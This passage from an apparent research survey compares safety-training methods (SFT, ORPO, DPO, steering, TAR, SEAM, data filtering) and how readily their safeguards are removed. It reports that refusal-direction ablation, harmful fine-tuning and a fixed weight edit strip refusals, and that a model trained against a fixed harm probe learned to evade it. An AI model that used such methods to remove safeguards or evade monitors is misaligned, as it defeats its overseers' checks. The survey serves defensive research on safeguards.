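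Minder and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction destroyed resistance to harmful requests in all their models, and those trained with comments lost the most. Pretraining on the comments therefore hadn't created a working backup for refusal. The models with early comments still made the best choices in the dilemmas, and the researchers conclude that values are stored more deeply than refusals. The test can't fully support that conclusion, because it removed a direction chosen for its effect on refusal. A fair comparison would also look for a direction that controls the value judgments and remove it. The researchers also measured values from the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, since models this small often hedged when they answered freely.

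*Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* leave the internal mechanisms to future work. Both released their models, and Minder and colleagues also released copies saved during pretraining. Researchers could use these models to test whether safety learned early depends on more weights or directions than safety learned late.

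## What controlled comparisons of training methods show

Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B base models with SFT, SFT on answers that begin with written safety reasoning, or ORPO. They then compared the models' behavior and internals.

### Behavior of the nine trained models

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w \;-\; \lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

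Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the model's average probabilities per token for the preferred and the rejected answer. The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second term falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to the odds of the rejected one. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.2, the odds are 1 and 0.25. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the first term is 0.693 and the second is 0.022.

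The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully in two tests, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the share of 250 harmless XSTest requests that it refused. The harmful requests in WildJailbreak are disguised, while StrongREJECT includes direct requests and six kinds of attack.

| Model and method | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | StrongREJECT, harmful answers | XSTest, refused |
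|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
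| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO models gave the fewest harmful answers, although in Qwen their lead over reasoning on StrongREJECT was too small to be meaningful. SFT produced the most over-refusal in every family without making the models especially safe. Reasoning helped much more on StrongREJECT than on WildJailbreak, and in Gemma it caused almost no over-refusal.

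But the training data weren't fully matched. The two SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails. If so, safety data made up a fifth of the examples in SFT and all of them in ORPO. ORPO's advantage could therefore come partly from its data, even though it ran for only about 260 training steps, against about 470 for the others.

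### Differences inside the models

In all three model families, the refusal directions of the SFT and ORPO models were more similar to each other than to that of the reasoning-trained model. Some of this similarity is unsurprising because ORPO's loss contains the SFT loss. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models also begin their answers with a marker that opens the reasoning, so their activations before the first word may reflect that marker instead of a refusal. But the reasoning-trained Llama model often refused direct requests without writing any reasoning, and its refusal direction also differed from those of the SFT and ORPO models.

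Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer, relative to the average length of that layer's activations. In Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked in the middle-to-late layers (from layer 22 to 27 or 30) after SFT and ORPO and then declined, while after reasoning-based training it rose gradually through the network. In Gemma, by contrast, it was greatest in the late layers after ORPO. The researchers interpret the gradual rise as refusal being distributed over more layers, but it could also mean that the model determines its answer in later layers. They computed only one direction per layer, so the result doesn't show whether refusal used more directions.

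Activation patching showed even larger differences between the families. In the next table, positive values mark parts that promote refusal, and negative values mark parts that oppose it.

| Model | SFT | Reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | Similar effects from all tested parts (+0.24 to +0.47 across SFT and ORPO) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | Same pattern as SFT |
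| Qwen | MLPs in the top layers promote refusal | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Reasoning-based training made one MLP stand out in each model family. This MLP promoted refusal in Llama but opposed it in Gemma and Qwen. The attention head in the Llama SFT model also opposed refusal. Disabling a part that opposes refusal should make the model refuse more, so such parts aren't weak points in the usual sense.

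Replacing single parts in Gemma had effects of 0.24 to 0.47, which suggests that refusal depends on several of these parts at once. Nguyen and colleagues call this even pattern redundant, but replacing one redundant part should change little. Replacing several together would help show which interpretation is right.

The layers with the largest effects in patching also weren't the best places to steer. Steering the reasoning-trained Gemma toward refusal in those layers lowered its rate of harmful answers on a WildJailbreak sample from 38.0% to 32.8%. Steering it in earlier layers, where the refusal direction was strong, lowered the rate from 36.0% to 17.2%. In the Qwen SFT model, steering the layers with the strongest refusal direction reduced harmful answers from 32.8% to 5.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions from 59.0% to 30.0%.

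### The proposed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe training should spread refusal across many components, let developers steer a model toward safety without reducing its capability, and let them correct its safety behavior with small, local edits. None of their methods achieved all three, which they call a trilemma.

Their evidence doesn't establish a general conflict. They fault reasoning for generating extra text and ORPO for over-refusal, but their three conditions cover neither problem. Gemma trained with ORPO comes close to meeting them. Its refusals depended on many parts of the model, and its knowledge score stayed between 44% and 47% under steering. Steering it away from refusal lowered over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The correction failed when the researchers edited a single attention head.

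That failure follows almost directly from the definitions, because if refusal doesn't depend on any small part of a model, editing a small part shouldn't change it much. Local edits might still add refusals, as Kasliwal and colleagues did by training channels that had contributed little to refusal. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed alignment suggests that the first two conditions can both be met, since it spread refusal out with little loss of general accuracy. But they didn't test whether small edits could correct the resulting models.

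Safety training that is easy to correct may also be easy to remove. A developer can use a small edit to reduce over-refusal, but anyone else with the weights can use a similar edit to reduce refusals of harmful requests. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the Qwen SFT model away from refusal, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0% and harmful answers rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. A company that keeps its weights private might be more willing to accept this risk for easier corrections than one that releases them. The study didn't test directional ablation or further fine-tuning, so it can't show which of the nine models would best resist removal of their safety training.

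The capability results are also imprecise. The knowledge test used only 200 MMLU questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% in one experiment and 57.0% in another with the steering strength set to zero, which should have had no effect. Each steering result comes from a single run. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the base models' scores, so it is unknown how much each method reduced capability. Refusal labels also changed between supposedly identical runs, as described earlier.

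The study used only one model size per family, so it can't show which features of a model, such as its size, data or architecture, caused the differences. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma's directions stayed more alike because Gemma learned from a larger model during pretraining, but they didn't test this.

### DPO and steering on the same data

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared DPO with three kinds of steering, using the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. DPO changes the weights, while steering changes the activations each time the model runs. Two of the steering methods add a fixed direction, computed either from the average difference between safe and unsafe answers or from a classifier. The third, flow-based steering, uses a small network to move activations from unsafe states toward safe ones.

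The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless instructions, without repeating DPO or recomputing the steering. The table gives the success rate of a role-play attack before and after this fine-tuning:

| Model | No added safeguard | DPO | Flow-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% | 65.2% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0.0% → 2.9% | 15.3% → 9.9% |
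| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% | 11.8% → 92.7% |
| Average | 41.1% → 73.5% | 2.7% → 43.6% | 30.8% → 60.2% |

On average, DPO gave the best protection both before and after fine-tuning, and the two fixed directions gave almost none. But how well safety persists depends on both the model and the attack. After fine-tuning, Llama kept nearly all the protection from DPO, while the larger Qwen lost most of it. Under an attack that discourages the usual refusal phrases, the DPO version of Llama went from 0.0% to 14.7%, and that of the larger Qwen went from 4.8% to 13.1%.

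Fine-tuning couldn't alter the steering itself, but it made steering less effective in both Qwen models by changing the model around it. The effect of fine-tuning also depended on which layer was steered. In Llama with flow-based steering, the success rate of the role-play attack fell slightly after fine-tuning when layer 16 was steered, as the table shows, but rose from 7.7% to 71.2% when layer 8 was steered.

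Developers had already tuned all three models before the experiment, which may have helped Llama. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied DPO directly to the Llama 3.1 base model, which then gave no harmful answers in the paper's test. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 67.0%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 raised it to 67.9%. The two studies used different tests and training settings, so earlier safety tuning is only one possible explanation for the difference in their results.

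The quality of the preference data also made a large difference. In the smallest Qwen model, DPO on the 5,406 pairs lowered the success rate of the second attack to 0.3%. DPO on the full dataset of 63,094 pairs, many of which didn't contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, lowered it only to 9.9%. With 200 of the better pairs, flow-based steering did better than DPO (27.4% compared with 33.5%). On average, both methods raised over-refusal from about 21% to 28%.

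### Other matched comparisons

Lu and colleagues came closer to matching the models' behavior before testing how well it lasted. They repeated the experiment from the first section using preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Averaged over three runs, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 9.1 percentage points in the copies that had seen web text late in pretraining and by 6.8 in those that had seen safety text. With a lower learning rate, the copies ended up with similar refusal rates. A difference in training history may therefore show only if later training is strong enough.

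Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, varied the loss used for later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. After the longest training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time with ORPO and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, it gave harmful answers 9.3% of the time and solved 73.5% of the problems. Averaged over all training lengths, the attack success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT and 9.1% for DPO. On the other three tasks, all six methods were within two points of one another. ORPO and DPO also trained on unsafe answers marked as rejected, so the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of the loss.

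*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains on activations directly, penalizing a model whenever a classifier detects harm in them. With a fixed classifier, the model learned to evade detection and remained harmful. Updating the classifier throughout training made the model safer. On Mistral 7B, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO when both had fewer than 5,000 training pairs, but not at 5,000.

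Removing refusal directions from these models changed their harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, by between −0.03 and +0.07. Doing the same to the standard Llama 3 8B chat model raised its score from 0.09 to 0.76. But the models trained this way explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and more often changed the subject or produced unusable or broken text, so removing a refusal direction could have little effect on them. The test also left out the DPO models, so it doesn't show which of the two methods protects better against this kind of edit.

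*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ways of disturbing activations during refusal training. Training without disturbances fitted the refusal examples best but left the model most vulnerable. Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced this vulnerability, and a more varied set of disturbances reduced it considerably more, even when the set was small.

Surveys of released models can't isolate the effect of the training method in this way. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), directional ablation removed far more refusals from models trained with DPO than from those trained with GRPO, but the GRPO group consisted of Qwen3 models, so the difference may come from the model family.

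### Methods that still lack a common test

No study appears to apply all six approaches to one base model and then measure behavior, internal structure and resistance to further training. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) compares several of them (SFT, SFT followed by DPO, reasoning-based SFT and rerouting) but measures only their behavior, using 20 attacks and a knowledge test. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* also includes rerouted models, but it builds them from Llama and Mistral and applies its own method to a smaller Qwen model.

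Researchers have run the same ablation tests on recovery training, rerouting and adversarial training on activations, but they applied these methods to finished chat models. No comparison of reasoning-based training with recovery training or latent adversarial training seems to have examined the models' internals. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering pretraining data with rerouting and latent adversarial training, but as ways to remove hazardous knowledge, not to strengthen refusals.

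Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that train a model on answers it generates during training, because each model would then have seen different data. They also didn't combine reasoning with preference training. Both omissions limit what the comparison can show about deliberative alignment, which uses written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The matched pair of OpenAI models from Yuan and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because the published tests cover only the models' outputs, not their internals.

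## Whether safety that resists removal must cost capability

Several of the methods above made safety harder to remove and also made models less useful. According to the entanglement argument, this is unavoidable:

1. If safety is separate from a model's general abilities, someone can remove it cheaply.
2. Safety that resists removal must therefore be entangled with those abilities, so that damaging one damages the other.
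3. Building entangled safety into a model must therefore cost capability.

The argument depends on what "cheaply" means. It could mean that the model stays as capable as before, or that removal takes little data, computing or skill. If a safeguard took a year to remove, but removing it left the model's abilities intact, it would resist removal without being entangled with those abilities. The last step of the argument also assumes that training can't tie safety to general abilities without weakening them.

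### Two costs that are easy to confuse

Let $C_0$ be a model's score on general tests before safety training, $C_1$ its score afterward, and $C_2$ its score once someone has removed the safety. Then

$$\text{installation cost} = C_0 - C_1, \qquad \text{removal cost} = C_1 - C_2.$$

If a model's capability score is 60 before safety training, 59 after it, and 30 once the safety is removed, then the training lowered the score by 1 point and the removal lowered it by 29. In the entanglement argument, resistance to removal implies that removal would greatly reduce capability, which in turn implies that the safety training did too.

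How much capability a model loses when someone removes its safety training depends on how carefully they work, so the relevant figure is the smallest loss anyone can achieve. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. When they chose the settings only for harmfulness, Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. When they allowed a loss of at most a tenth of the original score, the model still reached 0.89 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

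Installation and removal costs can come apart. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught reasoning models to refuse by training only a small adapter. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built models that lose general ability when someone fine-tunes them on harmful data. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, retested several safeguards, including tamper-resistant training (TAR), which rehearses harmful fine-tuning in advance. Together with two safeguards from *TamperBench*, CTRL and T-Vaccine, these give an example of each combination:

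| | Low removal cost | High removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low installation cost** | Small adapter: reasoning stays near its original level, and deleting the adapter restores the original model | Self-destructing model: 51.6% → 50.8% when installed, then below 30% after strong harmful fine-tuning |
| **High installation cost** | CTRL and T-Vaccine: 38–46% → 7–9% when installed, then at most a tenth of that lost in removal | TAR: answer quality 31.6 → 28.9 when installed, then 21.6 after partial removal |

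The TAR example is the weakest, because the same removal left its score on another knowledge test, MMLU, almost unchanged.

### Resistance without entanglement

Redundant mechanisms can make safety hard to remove even if each one is separate from general ability, because someone has to find and disable them all. Coalson and Hong used this approach in their progressive training, with almost no loss of general accuracy.

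Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data doesn't require entanglement either, and it cost the model in *Deep Ignorance* only one point on general knowledge. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared this approach with others by counting the fine-tuning steps needed to reach 60% on questions about hazardous biology:

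| Model | Steps at a lower learning rate | Steps at a higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 10 |
| Rerouting | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | Not reached after 510 | 126 |

Filtering lasted longest, but the learning rate had a large effect, so testing at only one rate can greatly overstate resistance. The filtered model also differed from the others in size and training data, and filtering protects specialized facts better than refusals.

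A third approach leaves the knowledge in place and makes fine-tuning inefficient or destructive.

### Tamper-resistant and self-destructing models

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will turn out safer. The goal is

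$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. The retain loss combines ordinary text prediction with a penalty for changing the model's activations on harmless text. For refusals, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss.

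For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the simulated attacker's loss as high as possible. The model learned to make this loss jump in the first few steps of fine-tuning, but it then fell quickly. Rewarding uncertain predictions from the fine-tuned copy of the model worked better and eventually hindered the simulated fine-tuning from start to finish.

After 26 kinds of fine-tuning, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model. Across three hazardous subjects, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. TAR protected refusals less well. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and TAR lowered the MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting a model with noise would also make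 it resist tampering, so resistance has little value unless the model stays useful.

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, deliberately creates a form of entanglement. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. One part of the training loss is the cosine similarity between them, which training pushes below zero. A small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful data then changes the ordinary loss by about

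$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} \approx -\eta\, g_a^{\top} g_b.$$

If $g_a$ is $(1,0)$, $g_b$ is $(-2,0)$ and $\eta$ is 0.1, the ordinary loss rises by 0.2, so the model gets worse at everything else as it learns to give harmful answers. Another part of the loss makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so the fine-tuning has to run longer and does more damage.

SEAM barely changed Llama-2 7B's average on four general tests. The model could still learn harmless tasks, scoring 17.3% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, compared with 18.8% for the original. After strong fine-tuning on kinds of harm that SEAM's training hadn't covered, its general score fell from 50.9% to 26.6%. The original model still scored 48.9% after the same fine-tuning but became very harmful. On these figures, installing entangled safety barely reduced capability, which contradicts the last step of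 the argument.

The entanglement held only against some kinds of removal. Kuo and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B and found that one fixed edit, with no fine-tuning, raised the attack success rate from 2% to 58%. An edit of this kind lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points. Installing SEAM also reduced capability more in this model, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0% to 63.0%.

### A theoretical limit on slowing fine-tuning

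Fine-tuning takes longer when the loss is sharply curved, because large steps overshoot. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with curvature up to $L$, the number of steps in the best general guarantee grows with $\sqrt{L}$, so quadrupling the curvature roughly doubles that number.

Rosati and colleagues increase the curvature without changing the model's answers. They enlarge some of a layer's weights and add another layer that cancels the enlargement. If each layer were a single number, a layer that multiplies by 3 would become one that multiplies by 3,000 followed by one that multiplies by 0.001. The result is the same, but adding 0.001 to the second number now doubles the result. In their tests, general scores changed by at most one percentage point, and fine-tuning made the model collapse once the enlargement was large enough.

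They also prove that anyone who understands the change can reverse it by making the model larger. The extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the safeguard's strength, so making the safeguard ten times stronger adds a roughly fixed amount. This theorem limits how much resistance such methods can provide, but it doesn't show that resistance reduces capability.

The method slows fine-tuning on any data, so it would also hinder people who want to adapt the model for harmless purposes, a drawback that general tests don't measure. SEAM is designed to avoid this problem by treating harmful and harmless training data differently.

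### Losing capability without gaining much resistance

Later tests found that TAR reduced capability more than Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. In Kuo and colleagues' version, the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%. Hossain and colleagues tested the released TAR model, which scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the unprotected Llama 3 8B. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight points of that drop, and wrong answers accounted for most of the rest.

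The protection was modest in comparison. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score after tampering from 0.88 to 0.76. Kuo and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 50.4% of the time against TAR, compared with 76.6% against the ordinary chat model.

Other safeguards reduced capability as much but gave less protection. CTRL and T-Vaccine left Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores no better than guessing, yet their average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. With SDD, another method meant to degrade a model during harmful fine-tuning, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's in two of the three models tested. All 21 models in the main comparison had harmfulness scores above 0.74 under the most effective attack, while losing at most a tenth of their MMLU-Pro score.

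Some of the capability loss came from poor settings. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two safeguards on three models, and the loss shrank in five of the six cases. A safeguard called Booster then lowered Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, but every version still scored at least 0.82 against the full attack.

### The alignment tax and the safety tax

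Evidence that ordinary safety training reduces capability is older and more plentiful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models by combining their weights was the best remedy they tested. The survey defines the "safety tax" as an inevitable loss from safety fine-tuning, so its definition assumes that a loss occurs. *SAVeR²* defines it as the fall in reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax can be zero.

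Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in reasoning models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. One kind had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other had long chains of thought:

| Model | Average of three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
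| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After training on short refusals, the model reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. It may have learned to think less about everything, because the safety examples contained almost no reasoning. It may also matter how closely the examples match the model's own reasoning. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on a science test after training on long safety reasoning from another DeepSeek model. But its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller improvement than short refusals produced.

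The length of the safety reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and capability. It also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training.

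Xue and Mirzasoleiman showed that much of the loss is avoidable even with the short refusals. They trained on the same kind of data but allowed each adapted matrix to change along only one direction. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as after full fine-tuning and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning had made changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, many more directions than safety seemed to need. In their simplified theory,

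$$\text{loss of ability} \propto \frac{\text{unneeded directions}}{\text{dimensions the ability uses}}.$$

Eight unneeded directions would damage an ability that uses 40 dimensions ten times as much as one that uses 400. This could explain why the method worked well for reasoning models but not for a model whose main ability was following instructions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also uses small adapters and treats the loss of general ability as a form of forgetting. Including safety data in pretraining can also cause little loss of general ability; *Alignment Pretraining* reports an average drop of at most four points.

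None of these results directly tests the entanglement argument, because the researchers didn't measure how hard the safety was to remove. Ordinary refusal training is usually easy to remove, so resistance to removal can hardly explain why it reduces capability. The adapter results do fit part of the argument. Safety that occupies one direction per matrix can be added with little loss of capability and is probably easy to remove, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested neither removal nor jailbreaks.

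### Lower scores and needless refusals

A model can become less useful by losing an ability or by refusing to use it. General tests mostly measure the first kind of loss. Kuo and colleagues' own safeguard, ART, trains a model to stay safe when someone removes a refusal direction. In Gemma 3 1B, it lowered the success rate of such removal from 93% to 49%, and most of its cost was over-refusal. The table compares it with recovery training, as measured by Coalson and Hong, and with the two methods that target fine-tuning. The general scores come from different tests, so only the changes within each row are meaningful:

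| Safeguard and model | General score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Llama 3 8B | 61.2 → 59.1 | 2% → 74% (XSTest) |
| ART, Gemma 3 1B | 25.8 → 24.9 | 0% → 11% (Alpaca) |
| TAR, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 → 47.4 | 0.1% → 2.4% (Alpaca) |
| SEAM, Llama-2 7B | 51.6 → 50.8 | 24% → 16% (XSTest) |

TAR's refusal rate might look much worse on XSTest, which detects many needless refusals that Alpaca misses.

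Over-refusal is weak evidence for the entanglement argument. A model that refuses a harmless question may still know the answer, and better training examples can often correct the refusal without weakening safety. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning-trained Gemma refused far fewer harmless requests than the SFT version and also gave fewer harmful answers. Adding ART to a TAR model lowered its refusals of harmless requests from 13.5% to 5.0%.

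### Which premise fails

The strongest argument that removal-resistant safety must reduce capability is that fine-tuning relies on a model's general ability to learn from examples. A developer who wants to block harmful learning but allow harmless learning must make the model respond differently to the two, even when they involve similar skills. Refusals are especially hard to protect because removing them doesn't require teaching the model anything new. Test results also support the argument. Of the safeguards that Kuo and colleagues tested by fine-tuning, TAR held up best, and the model with TAR lost far more general knowledge than the one with SEAM, the only other safeguard for which they measured knowledge.

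Other methods, however, made removal slower or harder with almost no drop in general test scores. Filtering did this by leaving knowledge out, progressive training by adding mechanisms, and Rosati and colleagues' method by making the loss steeper. None of them needed safety to share machinery with general ability. The premise that separate safety is easy to remove is therefore false if "easy" means with little effort. It may be true if "easy" means only with little lost ability, but then a safeguard can resist removal for a long time without being entangled with general ability.

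The claim that entangled safety must reduce capability has been neither proven nor refuted. SEAM is the clearest counterexample, but its entanglement disappeared under a different kind of removal. CTRL and T-Vaccine show that a large loss of capability doesn't guarantee resistance. Nobody can yet measure how much capability a model would lose with full resistance, because no safeguard in *TamperBench* achieved it. The benchmark left out models trained on filtered data, which lasted longest in Rosati and colleagues' comparison. Testing those models with the same range of attacks would show whether resistance with little loss of capability holds up for hazardous knowledge, but not whether it does for refusals, which are the harder case.
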